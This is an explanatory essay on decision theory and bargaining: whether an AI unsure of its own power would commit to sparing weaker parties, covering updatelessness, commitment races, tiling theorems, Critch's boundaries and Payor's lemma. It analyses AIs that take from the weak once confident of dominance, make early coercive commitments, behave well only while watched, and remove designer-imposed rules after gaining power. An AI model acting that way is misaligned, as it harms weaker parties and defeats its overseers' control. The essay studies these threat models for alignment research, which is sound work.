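In the condition derived above, an AI chooses to respect boundaries only if p, its prior chance of being dominant, is low enough. But p changes as the AI learns and thinks. An AI might put p at one half on Monday and at 99% on Friday, with good reasons on both days. The case for sparing the weak works only if the AI commits on Monday, or reasons on Friday as it would have on Monday. An AI that first considers the question on Friday may have no earlier view to return to.

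### Insurance has to come before the news

The economics of insurance contains a simple version of this problem. Two parties face a fair coin toss that will give one of them 100 units and the other nothing, and both have square-root utility. Without a contract, each has an expected utility of ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5. If they sign a contract to share the 100 units equally, each is sure of √50 ≈ 7.07. If someone announces the result before they sign, the winner has no reason to give away half of its 100 units, so there is no contract, and each party's expected utility before the announcement is only 5. A certain 25 units would also give a utility of 5, so each party should be willing to give up as much as 25 of its 50 insured units to delay the announcement until both have signed.

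Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, studied people who trade in perfect markets but are unsure of their own future resources. In a passage quoted in Still Titled's *social value of homo economicus* (2009), he asked how much a community should pay an outsider to tell everyone at once which future would come about. He answered "NONE". Economists now call the harm that early news does to insurance the Hirshleifer effect. Still Titled finds his answer contrary to common sense, and outside pure exchange it often would be, because people can use such news to decide what to plant or build. News about which of two AIs is stronger has fewer such uses.

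Respecting boundaries is like insurance in that stronger AIs give something up to protect weaker ones. But distant AIs sign no contract with each other, so the stronger AI learning that it is stronger is enough to undermine this insurance, even if no one else knows.

News can also arrive gradually. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which either the United States or China will gain a decisive advantage from AI, leaving the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Both have logarithmic utility, so each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. At even odds, each side values the gamble as much as a certain 100 units. A deal that gave each of them 100 would leave 9,800 units to divide, and this remainder measures how much they can gain by agreeing. The table gives the remainder as a share of the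 total for other odds, and for even odds with square-root utility.

| Chance that the favourite wins | Logarithmic utility | Square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 60.2% | 18.0% |
| 95% | 36.9% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 8.8% | 2.0% |

Some deal is possible until the outcome is certain, but the weaker side's terms get worse as the other side's odds improve. In Forethought's example, both sides accept an equal split only if each has at least about an 8% chance of winning. A favourite with a 99% chance insists on at least 91% of everything. Boundary respect has no terms to adjust, so a confident AI might accept it towards a small neighbour but not a serious rival.

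Waiting shrinks the remainder on average. If the favourite's chance is 90% and news will move it to either 85% or 95% with equal probability, the expected remainder falls from 6,016 units to about 5,590. Forethought proves this for any odds, because a rational agent cannot expect its estimate to rise, and the remainder shrinks more when the odds move apart than it grows when they move together. The favourite may still want to hold out for better terms, but the other side can offer it enough to sign early. Two AIs that have never met cannot make such an offer, so nobody can compensate the one that thinks it is ahead for committing today.

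### A prior that already favours dominance

An AI may never have thought it had even odds of being the stronger party. A language model learns a great deal about computers, weapons and human weaknesses before it can consider any policy. Suppose that by the time an AI can ask whether to spare the weak, its first estimate of the probability that it is stronger is 99.9%. Updateless reasoning then leads to the same conclusion as ordinary reasoning, because the AI has no earlier, lower estimate to use. Unless its utility is very concave or the weaker party holds very little, it will choose to take what the weaker party has.

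We could ask the AI to use a more neutral prior, as Harsanyi asked his observer to disregard what he knew. But the AI would need a reason to do this, and would need to know which of its beliefs to disregard. Demski and colleagues give an example that helps with both problems. In their version of counterfactual mugging, the coin may have any bias, and the agent watches Omega toss it several times for practice before the real toss. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10, and on tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads.

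If Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing the same practice tosses, the agent should use them, paying if it estimates the chance of heads at below 10/11 and refusing if above. If the agent starts out considering every bias equally likely, nine heads in a row raise its estimate to exactly 10/11, so it should refuse after ten. But if Omega averages over everything the agent might have seen during the practice tosses, the agent should pay no matter what it saw, as though the coin were fair.

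An AI's early evidence of its own strength is like the practice tosses. If stronger parties would decide whether to spare the AI based on what it would have done with the evidence it actually had, it should use that evidence, and if the evidence of its dominance is overwhelming, it should not spare anyone. It has a reason to disregard the evidence only if those parties judge it across all the evidence it might have had. That test is more demanding, because they must predict what the AI would have done after experiences it never had, and we have no particular reason to expect distant AIs to apply it.

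This makes the choice of prior partly a matter of convention among AIs that have never met. Several conventions might seem natural, such as equal chances for every AI, or chances weighted by when each AI appeared or how much it controls. Each favours some AIs over others, so an AI might commit early to accepting only the convention that suits it best.

### Binding oneself from now on

An updateful AI might avoid the need for an updateless prior by rewriting itself, before it knows its strength, into one that spares the weak. But it chooses its successor using everything it knows at the time. Suppose its utility is concave and p is its probability of being dominant. If it rewrites itself on Monday, when p is one half, it may well choose a successor that spares its neighbours. If it waits until Friday, when p is 99%, the same calculation favours a successor that takes from them, unless they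 hold almost nothing. Rewriting itself on Friday therefore cannot recover the policy that looked better on Monday.

Even on Monday, a causal agent might exclude from its new rule any distant AI that had already formed its view of the agent by modelling an earlier version, because the agent could no longer change that view by rewriting itself.

Anthony DiGiovanni's essay *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) defends causal agents against the charge that they cannot cooperate. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, though both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Two causal agents that can read each other's programs could still cooperate if each runs a program that cooperates only when the other's code is identical. This only works if each can inspect the other before either acts, which a dominant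 AI has no need to allow.

DiGiovanni also doubts that agents who accept losses for unmet partners will generally do better than causal agents. If accepting such losses is the better policy ex ante, a causal agent can commit to it in advance. An agent that adopts updateless reasoning only when the situation arises needs a further argument that its decision determines what other agents decide. Two agents that accept the same theory may still describe the problem differently, attend to different evidence or approximate the calculation in different ways. For an agent that commits to respecting boundaries only after learning of its dominance, q could therefore be close to zero.

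### Learning by thought alone

An AI could avoid every observation that might reveal its strength and still discover that it is dominant. It may already know how fast it runs, what hardware it can reach, how quickly it can improve and what the laws of physics allow. With enough calculation, it might deduce from these facts that nobody nearby could stop it, just as it could work out a distant digit of pi from the rules of arithmetic.

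Omega could use such a digit instead of a coin. An agent that has not yet calculated the digit, and has no idea whether it is odd or even, should want to be the kind of agent that pays. Once it does the calculation, it knows whether it is in the losing case. If it is, an agent that is updateless only about observations refuses to pay, because it learned this from a calculation rather than an observation. A logically updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before doing the calculation.

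Such an agent's prior is hard to specify. Ordinary probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1 from the start, so it can't describe an agent that learns by thinking. Logical induction, a theory that Scott Garrabrant and others published in 2016, allows beliefs to improve through thought alone. But Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, and they call its prior "terrible". An AI that fixed its policy after a moment's thought might put its chance of dominance at 3% or 97% for no good reason, but if it first thought for long enough to have sensible beliefs, it might already know that it was dominant.

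Demski and colleagues want an agent that acts as if it had updated on its calculations whenever that is to its advantage, as the agent does when Omega takes the practice tosses into account. They do not yet know how to build one. It is clear what an agent observes when a coin is tossed, but thinking changes many beliefs at once, so they treat the agent's entire set of beliefs as its observation. This raises a problem because, at any time, the agent has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities is much longer than any of those statements. They describe a possible repair by Sam Eisenstat, but say that several other problems remain. Earlier work by Demski and Martín Soto produced a version of updateless decision theory for such agents, though Demski and colleagues consider it "not a very good one".

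A commenter on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) proposed a compromise in which agents update on their calculations but not on their observations. These agents would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto replied that the line between calculations and observations is not sharp, and that some agents might refuse the compromise because they could gain by exploiting what others had worked out. The commenter was willing to give up some value for a simpler theory.

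Under the compromise, whether an AI respects its neighbours' boundaries depends heavily on how it learns that it is dominant. An AI that looks through a telescope and finds only weaker neighbours spares them, but one that deduces its dominance from engineering and physics does not. An AI powerful enough to be dangerous is probably also good at this sort of deduction.

### Commitment races

If learning can spoil a good policy, an agent might want to commit as early as possible. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this incentive can be disastrous. His argument concerns consequentialists, meaning agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how the present situation came about. He calls them "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and "cowards" because they usually give in to credible threats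 themselves.

The standard example is the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. The first to throw his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver can see that he can no longer turn. If both throw their wheels away at the same moment, they crash.

Suppose two AIs must divide 100 units and each can bind itself to fight unless it gets 90. If both wait, they get 50 each. If only one binds itself, the other gives in and gets 10. If both bind themselves, they fight and get nothing. Let x be the chance that the other AI waits. For an AI with linear utility, binding itself is worth 90x and waiting is worth 50x + 10 × (1 − x), so it should bind itself if x is above 20%. If both AIs follow this reasoning and bind themselves, they get nothing. With square-root utility, x would have to be above about 57%, so concave utility again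 makes an AI more cautious.

An AI that does not know its own power may therefore turn to early aggression as well as to restraint. Neither AI in the example needs to know that it is strong, because the demand works through the damage that a fight would do to both. An AI that waits and finds that it is weaker may have to accept whatever it is offered, so it has a reason to make its demand before it finds out. An AI could also commit from the start to taking everything if it turns out to be strong. Whether this looks better than committing to respect boundaries depends on the AI's prior. But an early demand achieves little against a party that would lose almost nothing in a fight, and a dominant AI can take what it wants.

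In a commitment race, the order in which each agent learns and commits matters, not the order of events by the clock. Kokotajlo describes agents that learn about each other, each on its own timeline, and give in to whatever commitments they have learned of by the time they choose. An AI can lose just by working out what another AI will demand before it has fixed its own demand. He thinks logical updatelessness makes the problem worse, because becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once. An AI therefore has a strong incentive to do it soon. If other AIs can model its thoughts, it also cannot bluff while it thinks things over.

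In his example of how this goes wrong, two AIs each resolve to resist and punish bullying, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other objects to any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could hope for. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war. Two AIs that have both resolved to punish anyone who crosses a boundary could likewise go to war over a star system that each regards as its own.

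Kokotajlo expected readers to object that threats and costly fights are rare among people. He replied that an AI could make a devastating commitment by altering its code, while people can rarely bind themselves at will. The AI could also make its commitment more credible, and it might be harder to retaliate against. It might care less about its reputation because it would have no reason to expect to meet other powerful bullies. He added that people do make brutal threats when no authority restrains them. Another objection was that an AI foolish enough to commit so hastily would also fall for other silly arguments for acting at once, which would make it harmless. He hoped this was true but did not think we should rely on it. He was not certain that commitment races were a big problem, though in a note added in September 2020 he counted them among the most important things to think about.

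### Whether capable AIs would avoid the race

Yudkowsky's reply to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* was that a rational agent should never fear information. In his view, learning can hurt an agent only if another agent punishes it for having learned, and the punisher would lose something too. Soto answered that his argument applies even to an updateless agent that reads everything, because it still has to decide, from its prior, which facts will change what it does. If its choice depends on the other party's demand, it can swerve to avoid a crash, but the other party can then exploit it by demanding more. Ignoring the demand prevents this exploitation but risks a crash. Soto sees no rule that settles this trade-off for every prior.

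An AI that spares the weak has decided not to let learning that it is dominant change how it treats others. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the AI's prior, so two updateless AIs with different priors may choose different policies.

Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to be clever enough to avoid wasteful outcomes, but Soto doubts that intelligence helps in this way. A sufficiently capable AI can beat a human at Go because the difficulty of the task is fixed, whereas beating a copy of yourself doesn't get easier as you improve, since the copy improves too. He thinks coordination between AIs is more like playing against a copy, because cleverer parties find better ways of cooperating but also better ways of getting slightly more for themselves.

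DiGiovanni makes a related distinction between problems where everyone prefers the same outcome and only needs a way to reach it, and bargaining problems, where several outcomes are better than a fight but the parties disagree about which to choose. He finds it plausible that advanced AIs could solve the first kind with conditional commitments. Boundary respect involves both kinds. Two AIs that agree on where the boundaries lie need only a commitment to respect them, but if they disagree, they have to bargain.

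A popular solution to commitment races is to make a fair demand and reject others' demands in proportion to how unfair they are. DiGiovanni objects that this ends the race only if almost everyone does it, or if the other party adjusts its demand to yours. But the other party may have decided not to adjust, as you did, to avoid being exploited. Two updateless AIs that ignore each other's demands are in effect playing Chicken with simultaneous moves, and each will be more aggressive the more its prior leads it to expect the other to yield.

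Yudkowsky had also suggested that parties with different ideas of fairness make a series of offers. Each starts from what it considers fair, then makes offers that are progressively worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side, until the two series meet. Neither party gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness. DiGiovanni objects that one party may refuse to take part. An AI that expects its opponent to back down may fear that a safe procedure will encourage the opponent to ask for more. The opponent could promise not to, but would have to prove what it would have demanded in circumstances that never arose.

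In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) should bind itself before it simulates any rival. Threats against it would then be pointless, because it could no longer give in. Within days, the author added notes reporting a potentially fatal flaw. The argument assumes that both parties can think clearly about what to commit to before either influences the other. By 16 April the author claimed only that the method might keep a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster. In the comments, a reader asked why an ASI would bargain with humanity for a share of something it could take. The answer was that it wouldn't, and that the post was about superintelligences on opposite sides of the universe.

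*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, studies changes to bargaining that make no party worse off than it would otherwise have been. It cites a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and others that gives conditions under which each agent would choose such a change for itself. No agent then does worse than if it had conceded everything the others demanded. This gives little protection to a weak party facing a dominant one, because it may lose everything by conceding everything. The agenda also calls for a better understanding of the assumptions behind the result, partly to judge when agents should commit to such changes.

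### When an agent keeps its decision rule

An AI that adopts an updateless policy of sparing the weak might still want to rewrite itself later. Demski and colleagues say that a property "tiles" if an agent with that property has no motive to change it. Causal decision theory does not tile when the agent expects to meet predictors, because the agent would rather become a different kind of agent.

Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once from its prior. They assume fairness, meaning that how well the agent does depends only on its outward behaviour, not on how it thinks or what it is made of. For any plan that involves rewriting itself, the agent has another that produces the same behaviour without rewriting. Under fairness the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

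Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because such an agent settles every decision in one enormous calculation and never has to trust its later self. A realistic agent cannot work out all its actions in advance. They therefore turn to Dai's first version of updateless decision theory, which chooses one action at a time. As in the case of the two numbered copies, such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself, which would give it a reason to rewrite itself.

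The second theorem removes that reason by assuming that the agent has no such coordination problems. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable". A third theorem replaces it with several narrower assumptions:

- Each act of rewriting changes only one of the agent's responses, and that change cannot force further rewriting.
- Rewriting a response is worth exactly as much as already having that response.
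- The agent knows that its later actions will come from its decision rule, though not which actions they will be.
- Its best response in one situation does not change once it takes account of its best response in another.
- It expects the choices it makes by this rule to be at least as good as the best available ones.

They compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also admit that the limits on rewriting are severe and that the proof relies heavily on the agent's ability to reason about itself.

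These results partly answer whether an AI would keep its policy after learning that it was dominant. An updateless agent that meets the assumptions has no motive to become updateful, however strong it turns out to be. But the theorems cover only the agent's decision rule and do not constrain its prior, so an updateless AI that was confident from the start that it was dominant would have just as little motive to abandon a policy of taking from others. The theorems also do not rule out an agent that is indifferent between keeping its rule and changing it.

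The fairness assumption may also fail between AIs. Stronger parties might spare only AIs that have visibly locked their own code, because they cannot trust the promises of any others. Two AIs that behave the same way would then be treated differently, and an updateless AI might have a reason to rewrite itself after all. None of the theorems covers an agent that is still unsure of the results of its own calculations, the kind of agent that faces the problem of learning by thought alone.

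### Fixing the policy in advance

Designers might be able to train an AI to respect boundaries while it is still weaker than they are, instead of waiting for it to reason its way to that policy. Because the AI would already have the policy, its first beliefs about its power and how quickly it could deduce its dominance would matter less.

This reply relies on the designers' ignorance instead of the AI's. The designers do not know which company's or country's AI will become dominant, so they have an ordinary reason to insure themselves, like the great powers in Forethought's example. The AI doesn't need its own reason to adopt the policy. But the argument then no longer predicts that AIs will choose by themselves to respect boundaries, and it doesn't address an AI whose designers never tried to teach it to do so.

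Relying on such a precommitment also assumes that training produces a policy covering a situation the AI has never been in. While it is weak, an AI that spares others because it has adopted the rule will behave much like one that spares them because it would be caught if it didn't. Designers who reward only the behaviour cannot easily tell which kind they are making, and the difference appears when the AI becomes dominant. Simulating the AI's victory might help, provided the AI believes the victory is real.

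Even if training succeeds, the AI has to keep the rule once it can change itself. The theorems give some assurance of this for updateless agents, but training may not produce them. DiGiovanni finds no clear reason why selection should favour such agents, and he cites evidence that some reinforcement learning algorithms, which train an AI by rewarding what it does, lead to choices that look causal in problems where a predictor anticipates the agent's choice. A dominant causal agent with a built-in rule against taking might regard the rule as an obstacle and remove it. Demski and colleagues hope their work will eventually show when humans can trust an AI's later decisions, but they say it is a long way from giving practical advice.

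Designers could instead put the rule outside the AI's control. Forethought suggests that two powers could have AI systems enforce their agreement, either by carrying out its terms even against the interests of whoever built them or by damaging their own side's assets if that side breaks it. The other power would have to verify that these systems worked as described. Like Buchanan's state, the enforcers could restrain an AI only while it was no stronger than they were.

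Finally, an early rule may be a bad one. Kokotajlo recalls resolving to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and says he is now glad that he could not actually commit himself then. Forethought worries that people will make irreversible deals before they are wise enough, and considers letting a future AI cancel a deal if one side badly misjudged the terms, given what that side could have known at the time. Regret alone would not be grounds for cancelling. A rule to respect boundaries could contain a similar clause, but a dominant AI would have a strong interest in finding that its designers had made a mistake, and nobody could overrule that finding.

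## 2022 and 2023: why the policy would protect boundaries rather than something else

The calculations so far compare leaving weaker parties alone with taking what they have, but an AI that does not yet know its own power could commit to other policies. It could promise every party an equal share of all resources, or merge its goals with everyone else's, as the two AIs do in one version of the bargain in Alexander's story. Either policy would protect it if it turned out to be weak. Critch argued that the AI is more likely to choose a policy that protects boundaries. He made the first part of the argument in 2022, in the opening essay of his *«Boundaries» Sequence*, and the second part in 2023.

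### A place to walk away to

The first part starts from a weakness in game theory. The folk theorems show that if players meet repeatedly, or can talk and bind themselves, a very large range of outcomes can be equilibria. Bargaining theory offers ways to pick one of them, such as the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. But Critch points out that both solutions need a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail.

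Utility theory does not supply this point, because we can add a constant to all of an agent's utilities without changing its choices, so no outcome is naturally its zero. John Nash noted in 1953 that what a party gets after failed talks can depend on what happened during them. If someone makes an unacceptable threat in a business negotiation, you might have him arrested instead of going home. A fixed disagreement point therefore exists only if something protects what each party goes back to. For many people this is their home and the norms that keep others out of it.

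For example, suppose a strong party holds 60 units and a weak party holds 20, and together they could produce 100. If each keeps what it has when talks fail, the Nash solution divides the extra 20 units equally, so they end with 70 and 30. Now suppose the strong party instead responds to failed talks by seizing the weak party's 20 units, losing 5 in the fighting. The disagreement point becomes 75 and 0, and the Nash solution gives them 87.5 and 12.5. The weak party's share falls by more than half, even though the two bargain in the same way.

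One reason to expect boundaries to come before sharing or merging is that parties negotiating over either need to know what happens if they refuse. Vladimir Nesov suggested in a comment that they might bargain over this as well. If they can't reach a deal without crossing a boundary, they move a step towards conflict and look for a deal within tighter, less comfortable boundaries. If that fails, they move another step.

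Critch suggests three ways to find the boundaries that fix the disagreement point. We can ask whether a strong enough physical barrier protects a boundary, whether a social convention protects it, and whether the parties would have agreed behind a veil of ignorance to respect it. A dominant party can break the barrier and ignore the convention, so only the third test is left. Critch explains why bargainers would benefit from boundaries but leaves open whether a party that expects to be dominant would agree to them.

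### Norms that strangers could arrive at

In 2023, Critch considered civilisations that cannot communicate. Stories about acausal trade often have one party simulate another, which he thinks is a poor model because if A and B simulate each other, the simulations never end. Each could instead write an argument about the other. He also thinks that trading with one partner at a time is inefficient, since a civilisation could work out what a great many others value and have all of them reward it at once. Civilisations could also agree on norms, and refuse to trade on terms they want to discourage.

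A norm of this kind has to occur to parties that have never met and may have little in common, and each has to expect it to occur to the others. Game theorists call such an option a Schelling point. Critch argued that boundaries make good Schelling points because anyone can notice a skin, a fence or a national border. He compared the norm that you should get my consent before entering my home with the norm that you should copy each season's fashions. Many people feel that the fashion norm matters less, and he claimed this is because it doesn't involve a boundary, though he put off arguing for the claim in detail. The same idea applies on a cosmic scale, where aliens should obtain our consent in some way before visiting Earth, and a distant civilisation should do so before filling our surroundings with copies of itself.

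Strangers would find it harder to agree on a norm of equal shares than on a norm of respecting boundaries. To divide resources equally, they would need a common measure of resources and a way to count parties, including a rule for an AI that splits into ten copies and claims ten shares. Respecting boundaries does not require a common measure, but the parties still have to agree on where the boundaries are and what counts as consent.

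One reader doubted that civilisations could find such shortcuts, and expected that trading with arbitrary partners would require accurate simulations of them. The same reader suggested that boundaries seem natural to us because anyone who breaks through them can expect a damaging fight. If so, our sense that consent matters comes from living among rough equals, and a mind that had never had an equal might not share it.

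### Payor's lemma

Critch's claim that arguments can replace simulations rests on results in logic. Critch (2016) showed that programs with limited computing power can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma by proving things about each other. Unlike programs that cooperate only with identical code, his can cooperate with programs written differently. They rely on a version of Löb's theorem, a result about statements that refer to their own provability. James Payor's lemma serves a similar purpose and has a shorter proof.

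Let x be the statement that every party cooperates, and write □x for "there is a proof of x". An arrow means "if … then". The lemma assumes that

□(□x → x) → x.

In words, the parties will cooperate if they can prove that a proof of everyone's cooperation would be enough to make everyone cooperate. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) describes this as checking that the group is trustworthy before joining it. The lemma concludes that x is true, and indeed provable:

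1. x → (□x → x). If everyone cooperates, then it is trivially true that everyone cooperates if there is a proof of it.
2. □x → □(□x → x). We have just proved step 1, so we can turn any proof of x into a proof of □x → x.
3. □x → x. This follows from step 2 and the assumption.
4. □(□x → x). We have proved step 3, so a proof of it exists.
5. x. This follows from step 4 and the assumption.

No party has to model another party that is modeling it. With the assumption included, the proof takes six lines, compared with about 18 for a proof that first proves Löb's theorem. If each party cooperates only when it has the proof of trust, nobody can exploit it, because it cooperates only with parties that provably cooperate.

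The lemma supports the claim that parties can check a norm by argument, but it does not favour any particular norm. The proof works just as well if x is the statement that all the parties merge their goals, or that the strong parties divide up the weak ones' territory. It also assumes that each party will act on the proof of trust, so it cannot start if even one party would take what it could regardless. The argument from ignorance was meant to answer whether a dominant AI would act on the proof.

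The parties also need to know how the others decide. Two programs can read each other's code, but distant civilisations can only guess, so they would need a version of the lemma that works with probabilities. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) suggests this may be possible, because Payor's lemma needs only two basic rules of inference, while Löb's theorem fails in some theories that let an agent hold uncertain beliefs about its own reasoning. But the encyclopedia entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still says the lemma would allow cooperation under uncertainty if this line of work succeeds.

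### Merging goals instead

Wei Dai raised two objections to Critch's 2023 essay. The first was that civilisations might not adopt norms at all. Each could instead work out its ultimate values, write them as a utility function, and merge it with everyone else's. Dai said he could not see how to tell whether this would happen. A merged agent would have some advantages over neighbours who respect each other's boundaries. It would not need defences, and it could use each star system for whatever best served the combined goals.

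Critch replied that merging leaves a party vulnerable. The parties must choose how to combine their utility functions, for instance by adding them, as in Harsanyi's theorem, or by multiplying them. One party might have rewritten itself beforehand to exaggerate its preferences, so that the merged agent would mostly serve its goals. Other civilisations might merge in opposition and overthrow the merged agent. Each party therefore has to decide whether to merge, with whom and how far, and Critch regards these as decisions about its boundary.

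A reader of an essay by Scott Garrabrant gave an example of a merger that one side should refuse. One AI wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips, and another wants to turn at least 60% into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If they build a successor that maximises the sum of their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the chances are 51% and 49%. The AI with the less likely goal can foresee this, so it won't agree. Another reader suggested that the AIs toss a coin they both trust and build a successor with only the winner's goal.

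Critch's reply shows that parties need boundaries before they can merge by consent, but not that they will keep those boundaries afterwards. Two AIs that respect each other's boundaries could still agree to merge completely. Respecting boundaries would therefore rule out forced mergers, but it would not necessarily lead to a universe of separate neighbours.

### Adding and multiplying

In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (2022), Garrabrant explains that adding and multiplying the parties' utilities require different information. Both require a weight for each party, which he takes to be the probability of being that party behind the veil of ignorance. Adding also requires a common scale for their utilities. Multiplying does not, because doubling one party's utilities multiplies every option's product by the same factor, which leaves the best option unchanged. Only multiplying requires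 a zero point for each party.

The table shows how each method would divide 100 units between a strong and a weak party. Both parties have linear utility, and the zero point is having nothing unless the table lists a different one.

| Case | Adding | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights and scales | any division | 50 and 50 |
| Strong party's utilities are ten times larger | 100 and 0 | 50 and 50 |
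| Strong party has nine tenths of the weight | 100 and 0 | 90 and 10 |
| Zero points are 60 and 20, what each party holds | any division | 70 and 30 |
| Zero points are 75 and 0, the result of conquest | any division | 87.5 and 12.5 |

If the parties add their utilities, the strong party can get everything by exaggerating how much it wants each unit. Garrabrant's example is Cookie Monster, who gets so much utility from each cookie that adding would give him nearly all our resources. Multiplying the utilities prevents this, and it never leaves the weak party with nothing as long as that party has some weight. Garrabrant also proves that, for any weights and zero points that allow every party to gain, the utilities can be scaled so that the utilitarian rule and the rule of helping the worst-off both lead to the same option as multiplying.

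The last two rows use the same method with different zero points, and they show that multiplying doesn't protect the weak party from the threat of conquest. Garrabrant suggests that understanding boundaries might tell us where to put the zero points. His method and Critch's boundaries therefore depend on each other, because the product needs a zero point and boundaries can supply one only if the strong party respects them.

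An AI might also have no reason to multiply utilities. *Total utilitarianism is fine* objects that agents with linear or convex utility would not want the safe, equal division behind the veil. An agent with convex utility, who values each further unit more than the last, might be as happy with a 25% chance of one unit as with half a unit for certain. Multiplying makes such agents compromise when they would prefer to gamble. In this example, it makes them as cautious as if their utility were logarithmic, and most of the protection for the weak comes from assuming that caution.

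Garrabrant accepts that his approach departs from standard expected utility theory. In one of his examples, Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob wants to move to Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which would suit him much better. They agree to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get it, because he does so well in the other cases. He doesn't get the job, and they keep the agreement. Garrabrant calls this updateless because the couple follow a plan that was fair across all the possibilities, including those that did not happen. A strong party that spared the weak for this reason would also have to care about fairness between what happened and what might have happened.

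In his reply to Dai, Critch cites Garrabrant's view that adding parties' utilities is like having no boundary between them, while multiplying is like having one. If three parties with equal weights divide 100 units to maximize the product of their utilities, each gets about 33. Suppose two of them instead form a group and add their utilities before multiplying by the third party's, with the same weight per party. The group gets about 67 units, but if one member's utilities are even slightly larger, that member gets all 67 and the other gets nothing. Garrabrant describes members of such a group as free to exploit each other. A party's safety therefore depends on whose utilities are added to its own.

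### Who draws the line

A norm of consent is useful only if the parties agree on what belongs to whom. Critch expects observers to find boundaries in the world, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is deeply controversial whether boundaries reflect the structure of the world or only our minds and conventions.

Critch later gave a formal measure of how well a boundary describes a system. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* (2023) explains that a boundary describes a system well if little information passes between the inside and the outside except through the boundary, and if the system's own choices help to keep it that way. It also suggests that what lies inside is usually what we control almost completely and don't expect to change. Your hand qualifies, unless someone is threatening to cut it off.

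If a boundary encloses whatever a party can reliably control, then a stronger party can shrink a weaker party's boundary by making a threat. Once a dominant AI has absorbed its neighbour, a single boundary around both may describe the world as well as the two old ones did. Critch's measure can show that a boundary is breaking down, but it gives no reason to restore it. A norm against conquest therefore also needs a rule about which past boundaries still count. National borders have the same problem. Critch describes wars as largely about violations of existing borders and about which new ones will exist afterwards.

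A strong party could also harm a weak one without touching anything inside the weak party's boundary. For example, an AI could surround a star with solar collectors and leave an inhabited planet in the dark. This would cross the planet's boundary only if that boundary includes the sunlight the planet has always received. If the AI gets to decide what the boundary includes, it can comply with the norm and still let the planet freeze.

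Consent raises a similar problem, because a much more capable party may be able to talk a weaker one into almost anything. Critch suggests that, in such cases, someone who lets you influence their beliefs should get true and helpful beliefs in return. But applying this norm requires judging what is true and helpful, which strangers may find harder to agree on than the position of a fence.

### Expansionist parties

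Dai's second objection was that most parties to these norms might be AIs that their makers created by accident. He thought that humans run a high risk of building AIs that do not share their values, and saw no reason to think that other civilisations do better. Such AIs might still want protection from stronger ones, since the argument from ignorance of one's own power does not require them to be kind. But Critch's evidence that the norms are easy to find comes largely from human moral thinking, which Critch regards as a rough attempt to work out what beings everywhere would agree on. Human morality is weaker evidence about what AIs would conclude if they share none of its history.

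Another reader expected the parties to be aggressive expansionists, because expansionists end up with the most resources. Critch supposes that every civilisation has some kind of influence over the norms. If influence grows with resources, expansionists would have most of it. Another commenter thought that more powerful beings would be less interested in cooperating, though even they would be unsure of their rank. This commenter was inclined to give the norms of more powerful beings more weight, but somewhat less than in proportion to their power.

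Expansionists might still want boundaries among themselves. Two equally strong AIs could avoid a ruinous war by agreeing that whoever reaches a star system first owns it. This rule is simple, any party could think of it, and a strong party could follow it without counting a weak civilisation as a party at all. Neither simplicity nor Payor's lemma determines whether the weak civilisation counts. An expansionist would favour a rule that includes weak civilisations only if it thought it might be in their place.

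Critch offers a different reason why the norms would not require anyone's extinction. Most existing species want to exist, so they are unlikely to agree to a norm that requires their own extinction. However, a species that others have already destroyed takes no part in the agreement, and the survivors may include those that destroyed it.

*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* argues that groups that respect boundaries will win out over time. It uses the example of angle shooting in poker, which means tricking other players into revealing information, such as by pretending to match a bet. If the table tolerates this, honest players leave for one that doesn't, and the cheats are left with each other. The essay compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which environments where people cooperate do better than ones where they cheat. The argument depends on the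 honest players being able to leave, and a civilisation cannot move its star system away from a conqueror.

Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not discover and obey the norms by default, and he says that the norms do not solve the problem of AI safety. He notes that humans often treat each other badly despite knowing better, and that even norms common throughout the universe could be broken, unlike laws of physics. Nesov argued in the comments that civilisations might well be able to work out such norms, but that the norms would matter little in the years before AI far surpasses us, when the parties are not yet in any stable relationship. Critch agreed that the norms were unlikely to decide how that period turns out.

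## From 2022: whether humans are among those the policy protects

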